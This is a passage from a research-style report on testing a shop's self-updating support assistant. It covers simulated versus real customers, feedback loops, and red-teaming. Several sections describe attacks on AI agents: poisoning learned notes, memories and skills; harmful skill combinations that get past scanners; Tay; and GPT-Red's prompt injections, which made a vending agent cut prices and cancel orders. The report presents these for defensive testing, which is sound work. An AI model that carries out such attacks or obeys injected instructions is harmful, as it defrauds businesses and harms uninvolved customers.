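If the event happened and the honest forecast was 40%, the score is 0.36. Moving the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09. That drop is three quarters of the improvement from knowing the answer. In the experiment, this formula fitted most groups of questions but overestimated the effect on the hardest.

The evidence for models in use is mixed. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers about past events with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests leakage. This figure probably overstates the inflation on a typical question, because the same kind of estimate was about twice the true average in the two Qwen copies. A separate comparison of four models from three companies, including GPT-5.5, found no significant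 leakage at their cutoffs, but it could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

Leakage also makes trading strategies look better. *DatedGPT* (2026) compares models trained only on text available at the time with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 for one model and from 3.37 to 3.52 for another. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports a larger effect, a 50% drop in the best trading agent's performance on data from after its model's release. Because this compares two different periods, changes in the market may explain part of the drop.

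The shop's private conversations are unlikely to be in a language model's training data, but the notes can contain information about their outcomes. If the rewriting program has used Tuesday's complaints and ratings to write the notes, a replay of Tuesday will overstate how well those notes work. The shop should therefore set aside a random sample of conversations before the program sees them. Setting aside 1,638 of each day's 10,000 would supply the new test set calculated above, but would leave the program about a sixth fewer conversations to learn from.

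## How past and simulated data differ from future use

Setting aside new conversations every night stops the shop from fitting its notes to the test, but those conversations still come from the past. Next week's customers may behave differently from past ones, and a language model that imitates customers may differ from both. Real customers respond to the assistant, so new notes can change what people ask for. If the shop gives the assistant a new ability, customers will use it in ways that no log contains. Adding more test cases of the same kind doesn't correct these errors.

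### How a language model plays a customer

Most testers prompt an ordinary assistant model to act as the user. The model receives a goal and some facts, such as a name, an order and a reason for returning it, and writes the customer's side of the conversation. τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, works this way. Chen (2026) explains in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that the τ-bench prompt instructs the model to reveal information gradually and not to invent any. The model writes a stop marker once it has achieved its goal, so it can't simulate a customer who gives up because the refund isn't worth the trouble.

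Other testers train a model on the users' side of real conversations. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that assistants prompted to play users keep to their goal but write like assistants, while trained simulators sound more natural but often stop before mentioning everything. To get both qualities, they trained a model on real users' messages, then rewarded it for conveying the details of its goal and for fooling a classifier that separates simulated users from real ones. They retrained the classifier every 25 steps because the simulator quickly learned to fool a fixed one by writing much longer messages in fewer turns.

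The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier specialised simulator. To pass this fairly lenient test, a conversation had to cover at least 80% of the required details, end properly and be classified as human by at least one of three detectors. Even if a simulator sounds human, an assistant's success rate with it may differ from its success rate with people. Measuring this difference requires testing the same assistant with both simulated and real customers.

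### The same assistant with real and simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people. The people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same GPT-5.2 agent. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and most general-purpose models gave it a higher score than people did.

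In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, gave those details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had at most three words, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulators were also more polite than people and less likely to accuse the agent of anything.

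The agent did worse, however, with the four simulators trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, treats low scores with trained user models as a sign that cooperative simulators hide an assistant's weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the four simulators' poor grasp of complicated instructions. That seems the better explanation here, because most of the four also scored low on overall similarity to people. The shop therefore shouldn't assume that a simulator is more accurate because the agent scores lower with it.

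Simulation can also understate an agent's success on some tasks and overstate it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, recruiting about 40 people for most groups. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. On tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

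The typical gap between simulation and people at a given level was 15.1 percentage points for US participants. The overall averages were much closer, at 50% in simulation and 45.2% with people, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. Some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, so some of the "impossible" tasks may have been failed by chance.

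The gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Selection can't explain this difference, because both groups did the same tasks. Changing the simulator also changed the agent's success rate on the full set of 115 retail tasks, from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. If the shop's simulated customers all write in the same style, the shop could miss a problem that affects only some of its real customers.

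### Customers who lose interest

The people in both studies were playing a role. Chen instead had records of 2,790 conversations in which customers of a Chinese matchmaking service talked to an AI sales agent and decided whether to spend their own money. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. For 374 of these conversations, a language model read the real conversation up to a chosen point and wrote the customer's next message, whereas in OpenAI's replay the model writes the assistant's reply. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages in the same way.

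| Customers | Reaction | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not buy | Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Did not buy | Considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Bought | Resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Bought | Considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

Where a real customer wrote "Busy", a simulated customer might ask about the price. The difference was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real replies and 75% of simulated ones showed the customer considering a purchase. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn to pitch too often.

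Telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested removed most of the average error. It still appeared slightly too keen in conversations with people who later didn't buy, and it now appeared too reluctant in conversations with people who did. Chen concludes that prompting can't solve the problem, but even a perfect simulator would show some of this pattern. A real customer may already know they are about to leave, while a simulator given only the conversation so far can at best reproduce the usual range of reactions to it. It will therefore look too keen when compared with customers who didn't buy and too reluctant when compared with those who did. The average error before the instruction was added is stronger evidence of a fault in the simulator.

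Other attempts to fix simulators with better prompts have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after mistakes. On 50 tasks, its politeness became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message on average, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier could still easily tell the two groups apart after every change of prompt.

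The shop particularly needs to know what customers do when the assistant disagrees with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares real users' next messages in WildChat, the public collection of conversations, with simulated ones. Real users argued more after the assistant challenged something they had said. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less and tended to repeat its request. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users, so the shop should compare several simulators before choosing one.

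Simulated ratings matter as much as simulated messages, because the update rule learns from them. When GPT-5.1 rated the agent in Zhou's study, its overall scores exceeded people's by 18% of the scale. If simulated customers give good ratings to polite replies that don't solve the problem, the rewriting program will favour politeness over solutions, and the simulated notes may move further from the real ones every night.

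Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many versions, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. The shop can also repeat Chen's comparison on its own logs with little effort. It would give the simulator real conversations that stop just before a customer's reply, then compare how often real and simulated customers accept the offer, argue or lose interest.

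### Customers who change over months

A simulated quarter also needs customers who come back with new problems and remember how the shop treated them. The simulated users in the memory study by Ma and colleagues kept the same hidden facts throughout. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) simulates people whose goals, plans, interests and knowledge change while their background, personality and habits stay fixed.

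Each character chooses a goal six times per simulated day. A language model writes several possible actions, with outcomes ranging from good to bad, and the program picks one at random. A judge model checks whether the action is possible under the current conditions. The consequences change a shared world, sometimes days later, and other characters learn only about changes they could observe.

The researchers included the random choice because the language model tended to make actions succeed. When they removed it, the share of actions that did not happen as stated fell from 49% to 19%. The shop's simulated customers might be unrealistic in the same way, with too many parcels arriving on time and too many repairs working the first time.

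E2Sim can make a long simulation less repetitive. Over 60 simulated days with ten characters, 22.3% of its actions were near-duplicates, compared with 60.5% to 73.5% for four methods that had a model write each day directly. Each method ran only once, and the model that generated the events also judged them. Results for consistency were mixed, and some of the simpler methods scored higher. Gong and colleagues measured whether events made sense within the simulated world but did not compare the characters with real people, so the results don't show that people's needs would change in the same way.

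### When the system changes its own data

Even perfect records of real customers would not show for certain what happens next, because a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Perdomo and colleagues founded the theory of this effect in 2020, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) survey it in *Performative Prediction*.

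Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Performative prediction replaces it with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results from putting model $\theta$ into use. Let $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ be the average error of model $\theta$ on data from $\mathcal{D}$. If the current model is $\phi$, the new model's risk in use is

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big]$$

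A back-test estimates the first term on the right, the new model's error on data that the old model helped to produce. The term in brackets is the effect of people responding to the new model, which they have not yet done.

Suppose that the share of customers who ask for a refund is 10% plus half the current refund rate. The old assistant never gave refunds, so 10% of customers in the logs asked for one. The new notes grant every request, and a back-test on those logs predicts that 10% of customers will get a refund. If $r_k$ is the refund rate in round $k$, then

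$$r_{k+1} = 0.10 + 0.5\, r_k$$

The rate starts at zero, rises to 10%, 15%, 17.5% and 18.75% in successive rounds, and settles at $0.10/(1-0.5) = 20\%$. The back-test gives the correct rate for the first round but only half the long-run rate. At 10,000 conversations a day and £40 per refund, the shop would budget £40,000 a day and end up paying £80,000.

### When repeated retraining settles

The same calculation illustrates the theory's main theorem, which concerns a developer who repeatedly fits the best model to the data that the last one produced:

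$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_\theta \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_k))$$

Three numbers determine whether this process is certain to settle. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The number $\beta$ limits how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the error, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the error around its best value. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model $\theta_{PS}$, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round:

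$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|$$

In the refund example, the model's only parameter can be the refund rate, which each retraining sets to the share of customers who asked for a refund in the latest data. With squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, and $\varepsilon$ is the factor of one half in the formula for requests, so the rate's distance from 20% halves every round. If requests rose by a full point for each point on the refund rate, the condition would fail, and the rate would climb by ten points per round until every customer asked for a refund.

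A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might do better on the data its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because nothing in the current data contradicts the current model. Once the shop reaches 20%, its refund forecast is correct every day, which may look like proof that the notes are sound.

If the shop then considers granting only half of the requests, a back-test on the latest logs predicts a refund rate of 10%. But fewer refunds would also lead to fewer requests, so the refund rate would settle at 6.7%. Both back-tests used accurate logs, yet the first predicted too low a rate and this one predicts too high a rate. To learn how strongly customers respond, the shop has to change the refund rate somewhere and measure how requests change. If it raises the refund rate by four points in one region and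 requests there rise by two points more than elsewhere, the one half in the formula is about right.

The theorem applies only to systems that meet all its assumptions, and convergence can fail if any one of them does not hold. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are also hard to calculate for a language model that rewrites notes in English. The basic theory further assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but customers who have learned to ask for refunds may keep asking even after the notes are restored from last month's snapshot.

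### A feedback loop measured in an experiment

A field experiment on a short-video platform shows how a temporary change can have lasting effects. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night viewing. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave a higher ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos in which celebrities told people to get some sleep. It left other users' recommendations unchanged.

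Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group that received the campaign, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Part of the increase lasted for several weeks after the platform stopped promoting the videos. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected little data that could correct the error. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then suggested more videos of the same kind.

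Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the increase. How it did so is less certain. Some users may have formed a new habit, but the platform's logs show that recommendations also changed after the campaign. A replay of earlier logs could not have predicted this well, because those logs would have contained few reactions to such videos. A test lasting only the campaign week would have missed the later effect.

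Simulations suggest that a feedback loop can also move individual and overall results in different directions. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models an online shop that periodically retrains its recommender on new purchases. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, while total sales became more concentrated on a few items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) uses similar simulations to argue that testers should follow recommenders over time instead of evaluating them once. In the support shop, each customer's rating could likewise improve while total refund requests rise.

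### Situations that no record contains

A driving log shows only what happened around the car that recorded it, so developers of self-driving cars run out of relevant data within seconds. In an open-loop test, the driving model outputs a path for each recorded scene, but its output doesn't affect the next scene. In a closed-loop test, the car's steering and braking determine what its sensors detect next. The other cars may still follow their recorded paths, in which case the traffic is called non-reactive.

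Suppose the recorded car drove at 15 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. In the replay, the tested car replaces the recorded car and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The replayed car behind keeps to its recorded speed and hits the tested car after about 3.7 seconds, although a real driver would probably have braked. The test then includes a crash that may have nothing to do with how well the tested car drove. Replay can also hide a mistake by the tested car. If the driver behind originally slowed to let the recorded car in, the replayed car will slow again even if the tested car merges without warning.

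Reactive traffic uses a program or a trained model to control the other cars, so they can respond. According to *DriveE2E* (2025), recorded traffic is realistic and makes tests repeatable but can't interact, while reactive traffic interacts but may behave unrealistically. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but tests with recorded traffic, because flaws in a reactive traffic model could cause a bad score.

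The traffic model therefore needs its own test. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) makes the tested car depart from the log in physically possible ways that force other cars to respond. It then checks whether those cars collide, leave the road or move in ways that real cars can't. The shop could test its simulated customers in a similar way by having the assistant refuse a request it granted in the log, although the shop would have no real reply to compare with the simulated one.

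Training with reactive traffic also helped slightly in *SimScale* (2025), raising the driving scores of two versions of a model from 43.7 to 44.4 and from 45.6 to 46.7, with fewer simulated examples. These differences are too small to show how much reactions matter for testing.

*RealEngine* (2025) compares driving models' open-loop scores with their scores in closed loop, where a model's steering affects what happens next. The same models scored lower in closed loop, by varying amounts. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, reports a related problem with models that simulate traffic. Their usual open-loop score, the distance between predicted and recorded paths, is a poor guide to how well they work in closed loop.

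A closed-loop score is better evidence because errors can build up as they would on a road. But both scores in *RealEngine* came from simulation, and the other cars in that comparison did not react, so the result doesn't show how the models would perform in real traffic. The trials that replaced simulated customers with people are a stronger check.

The recorded messages from the shop's customers do not change in response to the AI system's replies, so any test longer than one reply needs a simulated customer who can react.

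### New abilities

A new tool can create a larger gap than the one OpenAI measured between models with similar abilities, because the old records don't include how the assistant uses the tool or how customers respond. If the shop's assistant can now change delivery addresses, the logs may contain requests for this that the old assistant had to decline. But they don't contain what people will ask once they know it works, or what the assistant will do when an address change and a refund happen in the same conversation.

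The shop can at least calculate how much it doesn't know. Let $u$ be the share of future conversations that involve the new tool, and let $f$ be the failure rate that replay predicts for the rest. Even if $f$ is exactly right, the overall failure rate could be anywhere in the range

$$(1-u)f \;\le\; \text{overall failure rate} \;\le\; (1-u)f + u$$

If 5% of conversations involve the tool and $f$ is 0.3%, the range is 0.285% to 5.285%, or about 29 to 529 failures a day. Replaying ten times as many old conversations would not narrow it.

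The shop could quickly narrow this range by having employees play customers who want an address changed, using a copy of the order system. By the earlier calculation, 59 independent trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such conversations fail. The upper limit would then fall from 529 failures a day to about 54, provided that the employees make the kinds of requests customers will make.

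## Red-team exercises against a system that learns

A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to make a system fail, using the access that a real adversary or careless user would have. Employees who play ordinary customers can show how often a new tool fails in ordinary use, but fraudsters behave differently, looking for a request that works and then repeating it.

The team testing a frozen assistant tries to get a bad result immediately, such as a refund for an order that never existed. If the assistant learns, the team can also try to change its notes. A conversation that gains the attacker nothing today may leave behind a rule that causes the assistant to give wrongful refunds three weeks later to people who had no part in the attack. A committee advising the US Air Force points out in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) that an adversary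 can manipulate the data used to retrain a model after deployment as well as the data used to build it.

In the update loop, the attacker supplies some of the inputs $x_t$ and some of the feedback $f_t$. Let $z$ be everything the attacker contributes over the period, and let $Z$ be all the contributions that the attacker's access and budget allow. The risk of reaching an unacceptable state is then

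$$R^*_T = \max_{z \in Z} \Pr\left[\, s_t \in B \text{ for some } t \le T \mid z \,\right]$$

The earlier risk $R_T$ was an average over the histories the shop expects. This risk is the highest an attacker can cause, and a red team searches for a $z$ that brings the risk close to that maximum.

### Tay

The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft intended to learn from the people who talked to it. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Some users coordinated to make it offensive, and it was soon posting racist messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised in a blog post on 25 March. He wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this particular attack.

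Tay is an imperfect example of poisoned learning, because some of its worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user dictated, which requires no learning. A tester can distinguish learning from repetition by ending the attacker's conversation, loading a snapshot of the system's state and questioning the system from a new account. Any remaining effect of the attack must have come through the stored state.

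### Routes into the next state

Ratings are the easiest part of the loop for an outsider to reach, because any customer can leave one. An attacker needs fewer false ratings when the subject rarely comes up. If only 40 of the shop's 10,000 daily conversations concern a certain kettle, another 40 from fraudsters would add 0.4% to the traffic but make up half of what the rewriting program learns about that kettle. In Chen and colleagues' PoisonedEvolution experiment, an attacker supplied 10% of the records supporting a new skill. The attacker's content ended up in the finished skill in 546 of 600 trials with one learning system and 369 of 600 with another. The trials didn't measure how often the skills went on to do harm.

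One defence is to accept a new rule only if several independent sources support it. In a small test, this blocked all 25 poisoned candidates that came from a single group of records. But one person with several accounts can imitate independent customers, so the shop's red team should try that too.

A single false statement can cause later failures if the system stores it as a fact. In PASB, a 1,600-task benchmark that Chen and colleagues discuss, agents chose what to store from a five-turn conversation. The conversation was then cleared, and the agents answered neutral questions. Across 12 models, the later failure rate averaged 71.9% when the agent had stored something and 45.0% when it had not. The agents chose when to store, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap.

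A system's memory is safer if it records who said what. "The manager approved this refund" and "a customer says the manager approved this refund" should lead to different actions, but a summary can easily turn the second into the first. In AuthMem-Bench, another benchmark in the survey, labels recording each source's authority cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero over 350 pairs of cases, while success on authorised tasks barely changed.

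Tools that an agent acquires can spread an attack further, because the agent may use an old tool as a pattern for new ones. EVOMAL planted eight malicious skills and gave six models 153 programming tasks each. In 20% to 42% of the tasks, depending on the model, the agent stored a new skill that reproduced the planted pattern. The eight originals led to between 31 and 64 copies. Because the agent wrote these copies itself, they look more trustworthy than a skill imported from a stranger.

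Attackers can also target the gate. If it examines each candidate separately, it can pass several harmless-looking skills that do damage only in combination. Chen and colleagues report that 200 such sets got past six scanners 96% of the time on average, after the attackers had adjusted the sets using those scanners' answers. When one scanner also considered the skills already installed, the share that got past it fell from 69.0% to 22.5%, and it still approved 99.5% of harmless workflows. Restricting the shop's gate to answering "pass" or "fail" is meant to keep the rewriting program from fitting the test, but it also gives attackers less information to use.

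A gate that learns can also become more lenient over time. Suppose the shop's gate updates itself whenever an employee overrules it. An attacker who can get employees to approve enough borderline cases will change what the gate accepts next month. The shop should therefore save a version of the gate with every snapshot of the notes and occasionally test new notes against the old gate.

### How an exercise runs

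The steps below adapt a test cycle that Chen and colleagues propose, with an unattacked copy added for comparison.

1. Set the scope. The shop names the outcomes the team should try to cause, the systems it may touch and the conditions under which it must stop. It runs everything on a copy of the assistant and the order system.
2. Set the access. One team might get 20 customer accounts and no sight of the notes. Another might get an employee's login, to test what an insider could do.
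3. Save a snapshot. It includes the notes, tools, stored conversations, ratings and gate settings, because an attack can leave traces in any of them.
4. Attack. The team works for a fixed period, such as five simulated days, while ordinary simulated customers also use the assistant.
5. Let the system learn. The attackers stop, and the update rule runs for another 30 nights on ordinary conversations. A second copy starts from the same snapshot and receives the same ordinary conversations without the attack.
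6. Score both copies. The tester gives the probe set to snapshots from several nights and reads the notes.
7. Repair. Employees who don't know what the team did try to find the problem and remove it.
8. Resume learning and retest. The update rule runs for at least as long again, and the tester repeats the probes.

The unattacked copy matters because a system can become unsafe without an attacker. In one part of SkillMisevo-Bench, a test of agents that write their own skills, the rate of harmful behaviour in a new session was 16.0% with no malicious learning tasks, 35.3% after three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine. Without the comparison, a tester would blame the first three malicious tasks for the whole 35.3%, when they added about 19 percentage points.

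A single final score also doesn't show where an attack stopped. The shop can record whether the false rule reached the stored conversations, whether it entered the notes, whether the assistant used it, and whether anyone got a wrongful refund. All 21 agent configurations in SkillMisevo-Bench wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 still did harm in a new session. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the other six as safe, because an unsafe skill may do harm only when a task calls for it. If the shop's false rule concerns Christmas orders, 30 nights of simulated conversations in June won't trigger it, so the probe set has to include such orders.

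### Repair, and what happens when learning resumes

The quickest repair is to delete the bad rule, but the system may already have used it to write other things. In the SkillJack study, 80% of the attacks that worked through a skill still worked after researchers deleted the poisoned records behind it. Converting records into skills also made the poisoning harder to detect. With one learning method, a safety check detected 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills extracted from them.

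Restoring the snapshot from before the attack removes these later items too, along with everything useful the assistant has learned since. But suppose the fraudsters' conversations remain in the records and the rewriting program reads the past 30 days of conversations. The program may then find the same false ratings and write the same rule again the next night. The shop has to exclude the fraudulent records as well, and continue the retest for at least 30 nights in case it missed some. It should also save a copy of the damaged state before deleting anything, as evidence of how the rule got in.

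Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found plenty of work on how bad content enters a system and how to block a harmful action, but little evidence on such repairs or on what happens once adaptation resumes. They compared 12 groups of studies in detail. Ten directly observed unsafe behaviour, but none directly tested a return to an earlier state or checked that a deletion had worked, and only two offered partial evidence for each. The 12 groups are a selection, so these counts don't describe the whole field, but a shop that wants to know whether its repairs last will have to test them itself.

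Repairs can also remove useful learning. SafeEvolve, a method that rewrites or retires unsafe skills, cut harmful behaviour in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0% in two agent configurations. But success on ordinary tasks in those sessions also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. Testers would have missed this drop if they had measured only the learning period, when success hardly changed (58.4% before and 58.0% after).

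### GPT-Red, an automated attacker

A human team can't repeat such an exercise for every nightly update, so developers increasingly use programs as attackers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. These are instructions, hidden in material such as an email or a web page, that lead a model to act against its user or developer.

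GPT-Red's access is meant to resemble a real attacker's. When it attacks an agent that uses tools, it can change a single tool result, such as one web page, or a small set of unprotected files. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original text it will replace. It can test its attack on the target a limited number of times. After a test, it sometimes receives a record of everything the target did, and it often receives the probabilities the target assigned to each word. Few outsiders would have that much information, so GPT-Red's success rates may overstate what outsiders could achieve.

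OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which it attacks several defending models and both sides improve by competing. In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal and a place to insert its attack, then tests and revises the attack before submitting it. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task. Automatic checks reject attacks that exceed the permitted access. In early experiments with only one defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Adding different defenders made it look for each one's weaknesses. The full training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

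OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human red-teamers in scenarios from a public competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while people found one in 13%. Part of that lead comes from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could test. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

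GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised in a simulation and then used its best attack on the real agent. It got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in a chat message. In the competition scenarios, where GPT-Red hides the attack in a tool result, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. These figures mostly measure how well the model resists an attacker whose methods it has trained on. OpenAI also kept whole scenarios and types of attack that had worked before out of the training. The share of these attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The attacks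 were chosen for their strength, so these results understate the model's resistance in everyday use, but they are a better guide to how it would handle a determined attacker with a new method.

None of these results measures an attack on learning. The score depends on what the defender does in the current task, and the trial attacks don't change the defender's state. The shop could give an automated attacker a different goal, such as getting a made-up refund rule into the notes and keeping it there for 30 nights. Each try would then take a simulated month instead of one conversation, so 50 tries at 200 conversations a day would need 300,000 conversations. The shop could use fewer conversations by letting the attacker practise on a single nightly rewrite and running only its best few attacks for the full month.

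### The instructions shape the findings

An automated attacker still works from instructions that somebody wrote. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some gave worked examples or defined harm in detail, while others left both to the red-teamer.

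To measure the effect, the researchers took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three areas of risk (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy). They wrote three versions for each area, which named the risk broadly, more narrowly or as one specific harm. This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers used them on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. A judge model scored the 20,812 attempts that produced valid results.

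| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly, more narrowly, specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With examples, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

The effect of specificity varied by type of harm. Naming one specific harm raised the success rate for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7%, but lowered it for autonomy from 19.2% to 15.3% and for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm makes the targets refuse, while a narrow goal in other areas leaves the attacker with fewer ideas.

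The risk area affected an attack's odds of success almost as much as the target model did. Typical differences changed the odds by a factor of 1.24 between risk areas and 1.31 between target models. If two shops reported different attack success rates for their assistants, the difference could easily come from what they had asked their red teams to look for.

The findings on specificity are the firmest because the researchers varied it deliberately. They took length, examples and definitions as they were in the five original texts. The large gap for examples therefore comes from comparing a few documents that also differ in other ways, and producing more attacks from each document doesn't remove those differences. The experiment also involved no human red-teamers. Repeating it with a stronger model as the attacker gave the same main patterns.

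The shop should therefore use several sets of instructions. A team told to obtain wrongful refunds probably won't discover that the assistant can also learn, through its notes, to reveal other customers' addresses. One team could be asked broadly to make the assistant harm the business or its customers, and another could be given examples of past fraud. The shop should keep the instructions with the results so that next quarter's team can repeat the exercise or choose to test something else.

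### What a success or a failure proves

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If the shop runs the same plan 20 times from the same snapshot and the plan works six times, its estimated success rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 54%. The worst-case risk $R^*_T$ is the maximum over all plans, so it is at least as high as this plan's true success rate.

If no attack succeeds, the maximum could still be high, because the team may have missed the plan that works. The earlier calculation, in which 59 clean runs ruled out a failure rate above 5%, doesn't apply here, because it requires a random sample of what would happen in use and a red team tries only the attacks it thinks of. A clean result can support a narrower statement, such as "three experienced people with 20 accounts each failed to change the notes in five days". When attacks succeed, the shop can record how many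 conversations they needed and use that number to check whether the next version is harder to break.

A very low success rate offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.05% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 39% in 1,000 attempts and over 99% in 10,000. One success against a frozen assistant might cost the shop a refund, but against an assistant that learns, it could add a rule to the notes that stays until someone removes it.

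Testers can measure a detection rate by planting the faults themselves. The National Academies recommend this for hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave only when a particular input appears. Testers can't try every possible trigger, but they can simulate such an attack and check whether the monitoring system detects it. The shop could write 20 bad rules of different kinds, insert each one into a separate copy of the notes and count how many its gate catches. If it catches 18, the detection rate for rules like these is about 90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%. This rate applies only to the kinds of rules the testers thought of, so the red team should write some of the rules too.

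### Looking beyond the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that most AI red-teaming looks for flaws in a model and neglects the organisation around it. Red-teaming began in military planning as a way to question assumptions, a purpose they want to restore. They propose that red teams examine every stage of a system's life, from the decision to build it to its retirement, and include lawyers, managers and experts in the field where people will use it. They say the central question is what the organisation did, or failed to do, "that could lead to failure under real-world conditions".

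The argument is especially strong for a system that learns, because people are often part of the update rule. The shop's assistant might resist every fraudster, while the employee who approves its new notes accepts 30 changes late on a Friday without reading them carefully. If the support manager's bonus depends on ratings, nobody may want to ask why the ratings rose. A test that only sends messages to the assistant would miss both problems.

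But an exercise this broad is hard to finish or repeat. Testers can use a probe set to check whether the refund rule has changed, but not to score the decision to use AI in the first place. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, also want exercises to cover whole systems, but they propose a more limited approach based on cybersecurity practice. The red team imitates a particular adversary, follows written rules of engagement and reports its findings through an agreed process. Published work in the two fields differs widely. All 99 AI red-teaming papers they compared described attacks on an AI component, but none reported preparing the engagement or scanning the system for weak points. None of the 69 cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component.

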